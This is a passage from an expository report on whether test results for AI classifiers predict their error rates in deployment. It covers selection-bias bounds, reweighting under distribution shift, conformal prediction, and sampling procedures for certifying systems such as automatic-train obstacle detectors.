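Goldman and Tsotsos base part of their case against held-back test sets on Meng's identity, but their calculation assumes a correlation that no realistic test set could have. They suppose that the correlation between an image's selection and the model's accuracy is 0.1, and calculate that a tester would have to sample half of all possible images, or $5 \times 10^{19}$ out of $10^{20}$, to get within five percentage points of the true accuracy. Yet their paper also gives an upper limit on the squared correlation of $n/(N-n)$, where $n$ images come from a population of $N$. For a million images out of $10^{20}$, the correlation can be at most about one in ten million.

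Their more basic point still holds. Even a correlation of one in ten million would make the measured accuracy completely wrong in the worst case, because the population is so large. Correlations are therefore awkward to make assumptions about, since their meaning depends on the sizes of the sample and the population. It is easier to make assumptions about how much less likely some uses were to be logged than others. If the company in the example could show that every kind of use had at least half the average chance of being logged, the density ratio would be at most two, and the true error rate would be at most about 8%. Although this is a weak claim, the company would know it was true, which it can't say of its narrow range around 3.9%.

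### How pessimistic are these limits?

Each bound allows for the worst case that fits the stated knowledge, and the worst case seldom happens. A classifier that handles daylight well will usually get some night pictures right. The imaging algorithms in the previous section mostly lost only some of their performance at a new hospital. Polls are also far more accurate than their worst case. An average of 25 polls before the 2024 election put Kamala Harris 1.6 points ahead, and Trump won the two-party vote by 1.5. The polls therefore missed the lead by about three points, which is far smaller than the worst-case error of 49 points in a candidate's share.

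Pollsters have a good idea of how large their errors tend to be because every election gives them the true figure. Few AI systems get a similar check after deployment. If nobody checks a random sample of a product's uses, its developer never finds out how far off the test was, and the next developer has no record of past errors to learn from.

A sample can also be badly skewed and still give the right answer, because only differences connected with failure matter. Chooi found a correlation of about −0.0044 for Trump's vote when all respondents were included, but practically zero for Harris's vote, even though the same people had answered the same survey. Similarly, a test set with too many brown dogs does no harm if the classifier is equally good with dogs of every color. This counts against the thesis that trust requires a known deployment distribution, at least in its strongest form. To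 make a sound claim, a tester needs to know only the frequency of the cases that the system gets wrong, or a limit on how much that frequency could rise.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, object that the data defect correlation, Meng's name for $\rho$, applies only to estimates of a population average and does not account for errors in the answers themselves. They were defending a very large COVID-19 survey that other researchers had criticized for its bias, and they argue that the survey served its purpose well. Meng also stresses that the quality of data depends on the question. For AI systems, the objection is relevant to uses such as ranking two models, where a biased test often does no harm. It does not help a company that wants to state a failure rate, because a failure rate is a population average.

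Evidence from outside the test can justify a less pessimistic claim. An assessor may have reasons to expect a reliable system before testing starts, such as the record of earlier products from the same engineers. *Conservative Bayesian inference* combines such a belief with the test results. In the version in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), the assessor states only a little, for example a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target $\varepsilon$. The method then assumes the most pessimistic set of beliefs that agrees with this statement. If the tests are independent and $b$ is the failure rate that the customer will accept, the assessor's confidence after $n$ passes is at least

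$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-b)^n} .$$

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.01% needs about 830 passes to be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs about 3,270. Strong prior evidence can therefore save a lot of testing, but weak evidence can't. The test cases still have to come from the conditions of use, and experience with earlier products is weak evidence if those products worked under different conditions.

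Developers also need less evidence if they claim less. In *Bootstrapping confidence*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) suggest releasing automated vehicles in stages. At each stage, the developer needs only enough confidence that the vehicles will be safe for a limited amount of further driving. If they are, that record supports a larger next stage. The basic model assumes that every use has the same probability of a mishap, so each stage has to resemble the one before.

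Nobody can show from the test data alone that the worst case is too pessimistic. Suppose two classifiers give the same answer to every daytime photograph, but at night one is always right and the other is always wrong. They get identical results on every daytime test, however large, so no calculation on those results can tell them apart. Meng makes the same point about the correlation in a log. Every use in the log has $L_j = 1$, so the log has no information about how the missing uses differ. Anyone who could calculate the correlation from the log could also calculate the log's exact error, and wouldn't need the missing uses.

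A tighter claim therefore needs at least one premise from outside the test, and is only as reliable as that premise. For example, Chooi used the average correlation from the 2016 survey to correct the 2024 survey's estimates of Trump's vote in each state. The correction used only information available before election day, and it reduced the typical error from 13 percentage points to five. Chooi attributes this to the correlations being similar in the two years and warns that the correction may work less well in future elections, especially if the survey changes how it selects people.

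## Can reweighting or unlabelled deployment data correct for the gap?

A tester who picked the wrong mix of cases but knows the right one can correct the result without running new tests. The first tester of the dog-and-cat classifier chose 100 dogs and 900 cats and measured an accuracy of 94%. With three dogs for every four cats, as in Germany, dogs should make up 3/7 of the photographs. Wiesbrock notes that the tester could have allowed for this by weighting the results. Each dog then counts as (3/7)/0.1 = 4.286 photographs and each cat as (4/7)/0.9 = 0.635, so the accuracy becomes

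$$\frac{4.286 \times 85 + 0.635 \times 855}{1000} = 90.7\%.$$

The correction costs precision, because 100 dogs now determine 43% of the result. A rule of thumb that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) use in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* gives the *effective sample size*, the number of randomly drawn cases that would be about equally informative. If case $i$ has weight $w_i$, it is

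$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{100 \times 4.286^2 + 900 \times 0.635^2} \approx 455.$$

The second tester, who had only 100 cats and would have to give them even larger weights, would be left with the equivalent of 288 photographs. The rule ignores that the classifier gets dogs wrong more often than cats, which makes the results for dogs noisier. A direct calculation of the random error shows that the first tester's 1,000 photographs are equivalent to only about 335. Unlike Meng's figure, neither of these allows for selection bias.

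To reweight this way, the tester has to know the true proportions beforehand and have reason to believe that the dogs in the test resemble the customer's dogs.

### Weights from unlabelled inputs

Often nobody knows the proportions, but the customer can supply thousands of unlabelled photographs from its cameras. If the correct output for each input stays the same (covariate shift), these may be enough. *Importance weighting* gives each test case a weight equal to its density ratio:

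$$R_{\text{use}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[\,w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\,\big], \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}.$$

The previous section used an upper limit on this ratio to get a bound. Here the tester needs the ratio itself for every test case, and usually estimates it by training a second classifier on an equal mix of test and customer photographs to tell which source each came from. If this classifier gives a snowy scene an 80% chance of coming from the customer, such scenes are about 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as frequent among the customer's photographs as in the test set, so the scene gets a weight of 4.

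Tibshirani and colleagues tried this with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. In about 2% of cases, the forest gave a 100% probability that an input came from the new data, which made the weight infinite. They capped the probabilities at 99% to keep the weights finite. The cap did no harm in their experiment, where they had drawn both sets from the same collection and comparable cases existed. If the test contained no night pictures, the cap would just hide the problem. Weights can only adjust results the tester already has, so the bound for unseen cases from the previous section still applies to the night pictures.

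The method also fails if the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed, and the unlabelled inputs can't reveal this. Suppose a program diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. In the test, 10% of patients had flu. Fever occurred in 80% of the patients with flu and 10% of the others, so the program was wrong about 11% of all patients. At a new clinic, the unlabelled records show that 45% of patients have a fever. There are at least two possible explanations:

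- Flu has become more common but causes fever as often as before (label shift). Half of the patients must then have flu, and the program is wrong about 15% of all patients.
- The clinic sees more people with fevers, but a feverish patient is no more likely to have flu than before (covariate shift). The program is then wrong about 25%.

The test results and the clinic's records are the same in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which error rate is right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A user who assumes nothing about the classifier can work out its accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift determine how likely each possible output is to be correct for each input. Anyone who knew those probabilities could use them to build the best possible classifier.

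Before using importance weights, the user must know that the test covered every kind of input that occurs in deployment and that the correct output for a given input hasn't changed. Comparing test inputs with deployment inputs gives some evidence on coverage but none on whether the correct outputs have changed.

### A bound with one unknown term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that doesn't require the correct outputs to stay the same. One of their examples is a spam filter that developers trained on some people's email and want to give to a new user. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the bound for a model $h$ is

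$$R_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{test}}(h) + D + \lambda .$$

The divergence $D$ measures how different the two sets of inputs are for models of this type. Any two such models disagree on some fraction of the old emails and some fraction of the new user's emails, and $D$ is the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. It needs no labels, because it only compares the models with each other, and it is never larger than the total variation distance between the two sets of inputs.

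The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of the errors on old and new emails that any single model of this type could achieve. It is small if one filter could work well for everybody, and large if the new user considers spam what the others want to read. The developer can't compute it without correct labels for the new user's emails. If the test error is 6%, $D$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 4%, the filter is wrong about at most 20% of the new emails, but the developer can only guess at the 4%. To rely on the 20% limit, the developer has to know beforehand that people largely agree on what spam is.

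Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that no method can do without this term in the closely related problem of training a model for the new setting. Their main example amounts to a long street of numbered houses. The labelled cases all come from odd-numbered houses, where the right answer is always "no", and the deployment cases all come from even-numbered houses, where it is always "yes". Wherever the street is divided in two, the share of cases on each side is almost the same in both sets. The right answer for each house never changes, so this counts as covariate shift. Yet a model that is perfect on the odd-numbered houses is wrong on almost all the even-numbered ones. A developer who has no labels for the even-numbered houses can't distinguish this street from one where every answer is "no".

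By the theorem, even with covariate shift and very similar inputs, every learning method has some labelling on which, at least half of the time, it does no better than a coin toss. A second theorem gives the same result when $\lambda$ is small but the inputs differ too much. Similar inputs and a small $\lambda$ are together sufficient for learning to succeed, and assuming covariate shift as well adds nothing. Covariate shift is also a weak assumption for data such as photographs. Two photographs are almost never identical, so hardly any input occurs in both sets, and there are almost no pairs of labels that could contradict the assumption.

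The same paper shows that reweighting training data can increase error. It describes two situations with identical labelled data and identical unlabelled deployment inputs. Retraining on the reweighted data cuts the error from 100% to almost nothing in one situation, but raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that if the true labels were the worst possible ones, a model would have 0% accuracy in deployment, which practically never happens. The theorems rule out a guarantee without assumptions, but an estimate may still be good on the shifts that occur in practice.

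### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, and they tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Garg and colleagues use this to estimate accuracy in two steps. First, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled test cases below it equals the test error rate. If the dog-and-cat classifier got 6% of the test photographs wrong, the threshold is the score that 6% of the test photographs fall below. Then they apply the same threshold to the customer's unlabelled photographs. If 12% of those fall below it, the estimated error rate is 12%.

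The estimates were off by 0.8 percentage points on average for natural shifts of ImageNet, which include the rebuilt test set described earlier. They were within six points on most other datasets. The method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as when a classifier trained on terriers as its only dogs had to recognize poodles as dogs. Its estimates were then off by 7 to 18 points on average, compared with 21 to 32 for the four older methods tested.

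Garg and colleagues also analyzed a simple artificial problem in which a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature. The method estimated accuracy correctly however much the misleading feature's link to the correct answer changed. But when the range of the informative feature shrank, the method overestimated the classifier's accuracy. The user has to know in advance that the share of answers below the threshold will keep matching the share of errors, and checking this requires labelled deployment data.

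A small average error can hide a consistent bias. In Rosenfeld and Garg's comparison on 11 image datasets, the confidence-threshold method underestimated the error for 70% of the shifts. The underestimate tended to grow with the true error, so the method was least reliable for the large errors that users most need to know about.

### Looking for a rival that disagrees

Rosenfeld and Garg wanted an estimate of a classifier's performance on deployment data that would rarely be too optimistic. They train a second model, called a *critic*, to agree with the classifier on the test inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on the deployment inputs. If a critic can do both, its labels fit the test data, and if those labels were correct, the classifier would perform badly in deployment. If no simple critic can do both, the classifier probably performs acceptably there.

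For a classifier $h$ and another labelling $g$, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* $\Delta(h,g)$ as the rate of disagreement in deployment minus the rate on the test distribution. If $g$ is the true labelling $y^*$, disagreement is the same as error, so

$$R_{\text{use}}(h) = R_{\text{test}}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

Nobody knows $y^*$ in deployment, so they assume that the critic $c$ is at least as unfavorable to the classifier as the truth, that is, $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,c)$. With $n$ labelled test cases and $m$ unlabelled deployment cases, the following bound then holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the hats mark rates measured on the samples:

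$$R_{\text{use}}(h) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{test}}(h) + \hat\Delta(h,c) + \sqrt{\frac{(n+4m)\ln(1/\delta)}{2nm}} .$$

Suppose the classifier's test error is 6%, and the critic disagrees with it on 1% of the test photographs and 13% of the customer's. The first two terms are then 6% and 12%, which add up to 18%. With 1,000 photographs of each kind and 99% confidence, the last term adds almost 11 points, for a bound of about 29%. With 10,000 of each, it adds 3.4 points, for a bound of about 21%.

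The table gives results for classifiers trained in the usual ways. The critic's input was either all the classifier's internal features or only its final score for each class.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Shifts where the true error was no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% |
| Critic, using final scores | 15.0 points | 99% |
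| Critic, using all features | 28.1 points | 100% |
| Critic, using final scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% |

A cautious buyer would choose one of the two versions that held almost every time and accept a much looser figure. A known exception is classifiers trained to represent old and new inputs similarly, which leaves the critic less information to use. For these classifiers, the version that used final scores held for only 75% of the shifts.

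The weak point is the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, so a user who can't check the bound can't check the assumption either. Their evidence for the assumption is its record on 11 image collections, which is impressive. But the collections are a convenience sample of shifts, and to rely on that record a buyer has to know beforehand that the new shift is like them.

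Finding the critic that disagrees most is computationally infeasible, so developers train the critic on an easier substitute objective. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor substitute can miss that critic. The bound then looks tight but may be false. The paper proposes a better substitute.

Other recent methods draw on additional models or datasets. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticizes earlier estimators for taking all their evidence from the model under test, whose outputs become biased when the inputs shift. It adds a *foundation model*, a large model trained on very broad data, as a second source of evidence. The user then has to know that the foundation model is reliable on these inputs. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator on many labelled datasets, where the true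 accuracy is known, to predict a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. This depends on the new shift resembling those in the evaluator's training.

According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance still commonly assume that the relation between inputs and correct outputs is unchanged. The paper deals with cases where the population and the quality of the recorded data change at the same time. For example, a hospital might get older patients and a faulty blood analyzer in the same month.

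### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

*Conformal prediction* adds a range or set of possible answers to each prediction and guarantees that the correct one is included in, say, 90% of cases, but it doesn't estimate the system's error rate. Suppose a program predicts how loud an aircraft wing will be. The developer runs it on 99 measured wings not used in training (the *calibration* data) and sorts the 99 errors by size. If the 90th smallest error is 5 decibels, the program adds "plus or minus 5 decibels" to every later prediction.

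The guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model gets wide ranges. If the new wing comes from the same distribution as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The 90% is an average over all wings, and the share whose true value falls within the range may be much lower for one particular type.

If the mix of wings changes, the argument no longer works. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains this with two groups, one easy to predict and one hard. If the easy group is more common in the calibration data than in deployment, the calibration errors are smaller overall than the errors in deployment, so the predicted ranges are too narrow.

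Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect using 1,503 noise measurements of wing sections. In 5,000 random splits of the data, ranges with a 90% target included the true value 90.2% of the time. When they changed the mix of wing sections in the test data, this share fell to 82.2%.

Their solution is to weight the calibration errors by the density ratio $w$. For a new input $x$, calibration case $i$ gets the share

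$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j} w(X_j) + w(x)},$$

and the new case keeps the remaining share, which counts as an infinitely large error. The width of the range is the smallest error at which the shares of all calibration cases with errors up to that size add up to 90%. With the true weights, coverage returned to 90.8%, and with weights estimated by a classifier it was 91.0%. Coverage varied more from split to split than before, by about as much as the smaller effective sample size would predict.

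The weighted method usefully reveals when the evidence is too thin. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that the range becomes unlimited if the calibration cases' combined share of the total weight is below the target. Suppose the 99 calibration wings each have a weight of 1 and the new wing's type has a weight of 12. The calibration wings then have 99/111 = 89% of the total weight. This is below the 90% target, so the program can only answer that the noise could be anything, which is correct but useless to an engineer.

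The user must still know the weights or estimate them well, and must know that the correct output for a given input is unchanged. Newer variants such as *KMM-CP* (2026) rely on the same theorem, which also requires that every kind of input in deployment could have appeared in the calibration data.

### How coverage declines as conditions drift

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, asked how much coverage a user can lose when the type of shift is unknown. They give each calibration case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the user fixes in advance. If the cases are independent, and $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the distribution behind case $i$ and the one behind the new case, then

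$$\text{loss of coverage} \;\le\; \frac{2\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}.$$

If all the calibration data come from a distribution 2% away from deployment, a 90% guarantee falls to 86% at worst. This bound also covers changes in the correct outputs, which weighting by inputs can't handle. As with failure rates, many differences don't matter. A tighter version of the bound counts only differences in the model's errors, so a change in something the model rightly ignores doesn't lower the guarantee.

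A user who expects gradual drift can give recent cases more weight, for example by reducing the weight by 1% for each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most 0.01% per step, the loss is at most two percentage points. The bound is weaker after a sudden break. It allows a loss of up to 37 points when 100 cases have arrived since the break, and falls to five points only after about 300. Discounting old cases also limits how much evidence the user can accumulate, because the effective sample size is at most about 200 cases, however long the record.

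Barber and colleagues tested this on electricity data from two Australian states between 1996 and 1999, predicting how much power flowed between them at 3,444 time points. The ordinary method covered the true value 85.2% of the time instead of the target 90%, and most of the shortfall came during a long, noisier stretch in the middle. Giving recent cases more weight raised coverage to 89.0%. When they shuffled the data into random order, the ordinary method reached 89.9%, which confirms that drift had caused the shortfall.

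The user doesn't need to know the rate of drift exactly, only that recent cases resemble the next one more than older cases do. But this approach needs the correct outputs for recent cases. A grid operator soon learns how much power flowed, but for the five-year breast cancer predictions mentioned earlier, the newest calibration cases are five years old when a clinic can first use them.

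## Can a developer describe the deployment distribution precisely enough to sample from it?

The corrections in the previous section all depend on assumptions about how test cases differ from deployment cases. A tester can avoid those assumptions by drawing test cases at random from the deployment distribution, but needs a description of the distribution precise enough to sample from.

### A written procedure for drawing cases

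Nessler and colleagues ask for a *technical distribution*, a written procedure for collecting one random case at a time, so that repeated draws would cover the whole intended use. They accept that nobody can write down the probability of every photograph or X-ray a real system will receive. For a medical system, the procedure would have to specify the X-ray machine, how staff position the patients and which patients the system is for. People who know the field but didn't help to build the system should all understand the procedure the same way.

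"Photographs of dogs and cats in Germany" isn't a clear enough description for testing the classifier from the first section, because one tester might go to a park and another might search the internet. It would be better to number every picture of a dog or cat that the customer's cameras take in a year, and then draw numbers at random. The exact procedure matters because testers who instead chose random moments and selected the next picture after each one would favor pictures that follow a long gap, and end up with too many from the quiet hours of the night.

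Testers can follow this procedure without knowing how many of the animals are dogs or how often it is dark, because random draws reproduce the proportions on average, even for features that nobody has thought of. They only need to be able to reach the cases and draw from them at random, so the thesis that trust requires a known deployment distribution is too strong if it means that someone must know the frequencies. But the cases have to exist, and there are none to number before the customer has installed any cameras.

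Besides the technical distribution, Nessler and colleagues require minimum performance levels and a test on random cases that testers draw only after training. Engineers usually calculate risk from a component's given probability of failure. For a learned system, the developer should instead decide how much risk is acceptable and derive from that the failure rate the test has to show.

A limit on the average error rate may not be enough. In an example by Wiesbrock, an automatic train is allowed to miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. A system that misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and one in 50 million with dark skin would roughly meet this limit if both groups were equally common. The limit therefore has to apply to each group separately.

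### The argument against fixed test sets

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that a regulator could assemble one excellent test set and use it for every product of the same type, though this would save a lot of work. Researchers use fixed benchmarks to compare learning methods, so it matters less to them whether a particular model works anywhere else. A company that wants a certificate has one specific product and is free to improve its training data however it can, such as by adding difficult or artificial cases. If its engineers remember that the test set has many black dogs on sofas, they can train on more of those, and the score will rise by more than performance in use does.

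A company can read a fixed sampling procedure in advance without weakening the test, because the only way to prepare for a new random draw is to prepare for the real conditions of use. However, testers need new labelled cases for every product. They could draw a large supply at once, keep it secret and use each case only once, as long as the conditions of use don't change in the meantime.

Nessler and colleagues also oppose rules that require representative training data. Learning algorithms don't give every example the same influence, so balanced data don't guarantee a balanced model, and only a test of the finished model can show how it behaves. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) report that their working group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railway company SNCF and other firms, disagreed about requiring representativeness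 only of the test set. They warn that developers might then discover weak training data late, at greater cost, and that one level of checking would disappear. These are good reasons to check the training data, but the training data still aren't evidence of the failure rate.

### What an operational design domain leaves out

Makers of automated vehicles usually describe the intended use with an *operational design domain*, a list of the conditions in which the system is meant to work. It can restrict the places, the weather, the time of day and the kinds of road or traffic. Testers can use the list to check that they have tried every condition on it. It also shows where the system shouldn't operate.

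But nobody can draw a random case from a list of permitted conditions, because the list doesn't include how often each condition occurs. A domain that permits fog can cover both a railway line with five foggy days a year and one with 50. Both testers of the dog-and-cat classifier stayed within the domain "dogs and cats" and still reached opposite verdicts.

Engineers often turn such a list into tests by combining the conditions systematically, which is called *combinatorial testing*. This is a good way to find faults, but because rare combinations get about as many tests as common ones, the failure rate in the tests doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

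### Adding the frequencies

Wiesbrock proposes a method for adding the missing frequencies and demonstrates it on obstacle detection for automatic trains, with mostly illustrative numbers.

Engineers start with an *ontology*, a structured list of everything that can appear in a scene, the features of each item, and the classes of each feature. For example, a track belongs to an urban, regional, freight or high-speed line. It has three to seven sections, each with a length class, a curvature class and a bend to the left or right. Other parts of the ontology cover weather, signals, stations, woods, and roads with cars that cross the track. A complete set of choices, such as a foggy morning on an urban line with five short, curved sections, is an *abstract test case*.

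The engineers then enter how often each class occurs, one feature at a time. In the example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% carry freight, each season takes up a quarter of the year, and left and right bends are equally common. A few parameters are enough to describe wind speeds in Germany, because they follow a well-known family of curves. Weather services and railway institutes can supply many of these figures.

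The features also depend on each other. Some dependencies are strict, such as that it doesn't snow when the temperature is warm or hot. Others are tendencies, such as that the temperature rises toward midday and then falls, or that faster lines have longer, straighter sections.

An algorithm completes these entries to a *joint distribution*, which gives the probability of every combination. Wiesbrock compares the task to delivering bread from bakeries to shops at the lowest cost. The number of loaves that each bakery makes and each shop sells is fixed, and only the deliveries are open. Here the frequencies of the single features are fixed, and the algorithm chooses the combinations that stray least from the stated dependency. Let $p_1(i)$ and $p_2(j)$ be the frequencies of the classes of two features, such as time of day and temperature. If $F(i)$ is the temperature expected at time $i$ and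 $d$ measures distance, the algorithm looks for the joint distribution $p$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i,j} d\big(F(i),j\big)\,p(i,j) \quad\text{while keeping}\quad \sum_j p(i,j)=p_1(i), \quad \sum_i p(i,j)=p_2(j).$$

Real dependencies are looser than this, so the engineers can add noise. With no noise, the temperature follows the time of day as closely as the frequencies allow, and with maximum noise the two are independent. Adding noise doesn't change the frequencies of the individual features.

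Testers can now draw abstract cases at random and fill in the details. If a case includes a "fast" vehicle, for example, they draw a speed between 50 and 150 km/h. They then render the scene as images for the detector.

A stopping rule settles the number of tests in advance. Suppose the customer tolerates a failure rate of $p_0$ and the developer expects the true rate to be about half of that, $p = p_0/2$. The number of tests should then be at least

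$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\, s + z_\beta\, s_0}{p_0-p}\right)^2, \qquad s^2 = p(1-p), \qquad s_0^2 = p_0(1-p_0).$$

Here $s$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations of a single pass-or-fail result at the two failure rates, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of rejecting a system that is as good as the developer expects, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of passing one whose failure rate is $p_0$. If both risks are 5%, both values of $z$ from the normal distribution are 1.645. For $p_0 = 0.1\%$, the formula then gives about 31,500 tests. The system should fail about 16 of them if it is as good as expected and about 32 if its failure rate is $p_0$.

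This is ten times the 3,000 failure-free tests that support the same limit, but a good product is less likely to be rejected. A system with a failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. The formula requires about 32 million tests to show that a detector finds 99.9999% of people on the track, so Wiesbrock recommends using the method together with simulation.

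### Correct frequencies and a wrong combination

A developer can get the frequency of every feature right and still get the joint distribution wrong. Suppose the sun is low in 10% of scenes and fog is present in 5%. A detector misses 0.1% of obstacles in most conditions, but 20% when the sun is low and there is fog. Its overall miss rate depends on the share of scenes with both, which could be anywhere from 0% to 5%.

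| | Low sun | Other light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | $x$ | 5% − $x$ | 5% |
| No fog | 10% − $x$ | 85% + $x$ | 95% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Any value of $x$ between 0 and 5% gives the same totals. If obstacles are equally likely in all scenes, the detector's overall miss rate is

$$0.001\,(1-x) + 0.2\,x.$$

If an engineer enters no dependency between fog and sunlight, the features are independent, so $x$ is 0.5% and the miss rate is 0.2%. Another engineer knows that fog is more common in the morning and evening, and enters a dependency without noise. The algorithm then puts all the fog into scenes with a low sun, so $x$ is 5% and the miss rate is 1.1%. A customer who tolerates a miss rate of 0.5% would accept the detector in the first case and reject it in the second, although both engineers entered the same correct frequencies.

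Wiesbrock notes that for two features with $n$ and $m$ classes, the single frequencies leave $(n-1)(m-1)$ numbers undetermined. That is only one number in the example, but the count grows quickly with more features. Ten features with four classes each have more than a million combinations, and their single frequencies determine only 30 numbers, so the rest have to come from the stated dependencies.

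Engineers can often measure a dependency instead of guessing it. In 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, they would find about five with both fog and a low sun if the first engineer is right, and about 50 if the second is. They wouldn't need to know whether the detector got those scenes right. Wiesbrock also suggests setting the noise from the correlation in real data. Measuring a dependency is much harder for rare combinations, such as a person on the track in fog, and someone has to suspect the dependency first. Wiesbrock's example leaves out some dependencies for simplicity, such as cars slowing down as they approach the railway crossing.

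If testers draw 1,000 cases from the first engineer's model, only about five will have fog and a low sun, and they should expect one miss among them. If they instead run 250 tests of each of the four combinations, they should see about 50 misses in fog with a low sun, which would be much harder to overlook. They can report a separate miss rate for each combination and weight the rates afterwards by how common each combination is. If someone later finds a better value for $x$, they can update the result without running new tests.

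### Errors that the model can't reveal

The stopping rule allows for bad luck in drawing cases from the model but not for errors in the model itself, and some of the model's frequencies will be rough estimates. For example, the yearly frequency of fog in Germany differs from how often trains meet fog, because some lines follow foggy river valleys and more trains run by day than by night. Where no data exist, Wiesbrock suggests deriving a distribution from general statistical theory.

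Engineers can allow for such errors if they have evidence of how large the errors can be. For example, if they can show that no combination is more than four times as frequent in use as in the model, the density-ratio bound from earlier applies, and a failure rate of 0.2% under the model means at most 0.8% in use.

A feature missing from the ontology is a worse problem, because its frequency in the model is zero. If nobody lists fallen trees, no rendered scene will contain one, however many scenes the testers draw. Even familiar things are hard to define. Delseny and colleagues point out that a dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but engineers must then define a person. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard observe that showing a sample is not representative is easier than showing that it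 is, and that even this depends on how well people understand the population. That understanding doesn't include rare events nobody foresaw, but a large enough random sample from real operation can include them.

Rendered pictures may also differ from real ones. A detector might find a rendered person in rendered fog more easily than a real person in real fog, and the measured failure rate would then be too low even if the simulation included every situation at its real frequency. Testers can compare rendered and real pictures of common situations, but they can't easily do this for the rare and dangerous ones, which are the main reason for using a simulator. Nessler and colleagues say that reality usually differs at least slightly from a simulation, and that a valid test relies on real data. They would let artificial cases replace some of the real ones only with a precise mathematical argument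 for the specific application.

There is little evidence so far on how well the method works in practice. Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than combinatorial testing in experiments with a simple example. The German research project AI-LOK used a rudimentary model of the railway to produce simulated tests for an object detector. Wiesbrock says the next step is a detailed trial on a concrete AI system and a comparison with conventional methods.

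### Is the demand unrealistic?

Delseny and colleagues write that if the distribution of a population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample from it is representative. This is right when someone has already collected a sample and wants to defend it by comparing it with the population. It is too strong when the sample comes from a documented random draw, because the procedure is the evidence. Pollsters can draw such a sample without knowing the distribution of opinions, as long as they have a way to give everyone a known chance of selection.

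Whether testers can do something similar depends on the application. Delseny and colleagues contrast two examples. For a breast cancer detector, staff took nearly 90,000 mammograms of the same part of the body using a carefully controlled process. The images differed mainly because of characteristics like age, genetics and body size, so sampling by those characteristics can reduce some of the bias. For a system that must recognize objects in video from an open environment, they consider this approach futile unless the developer severely restricts the domain.

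Nessler and colleagues wrote their paper partly to answer the view that real guarantees for AI systems are unrealistic and too complex, which they saw in the draft of the EU's AI Act and in the work on technical standards. They reply that a certificate creates a false sense of trust if no test supports such a guarantee, and that high confidence requires many test cases. Testers can save some effort by drawing critical cases more often and correcting for this in the calculation. Nessler and colleagues also cite their experience with a certification scheme they had tried in several pilot projects.

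One of the three works for the certification company behind that scheme, which has an interest in the answer. In its position paper, TÜV AUSTRIA (2023) asked for the same three elements as the binding core of every assessment. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scheme's auditors have since examined several AI systems already in production. Meeting the demand is therefore feasible for some products, but the companies that choose an audit may be those whose products are easy to describe. Even so, inadequate definitions of the domain were among the common faults the auditors found. Nessler and colleagues also admit that documenting all this for a certificate pushes even advanced developers to their limits.

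Wiesbrock answers the same charge by saying that any approximation of the population is better than none. This is reasonable for planning tests and finding gaps in the training data, but riskier as a defence of a stated failure rate. The engineer who treated fog and sunlight as independent also had an approximation, and it made the detector look more than five times as reliable as it would be if fog occurred only with a low sun.

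A developer who can't describe part of the domain can also exclude that part from the model's use. Delseny and colleagues say that the use of a model must be restricted if its operational design domain isn't fully known. In the earlier example, untested night pictures raised the provable upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to about 2.1%. If the customer switches the classifier off at night, the limit returns to 0.1% without new tests, but someone else has to sort the night pictures.

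## How well can tests predict the behaviour of a general-purpose language model in use?

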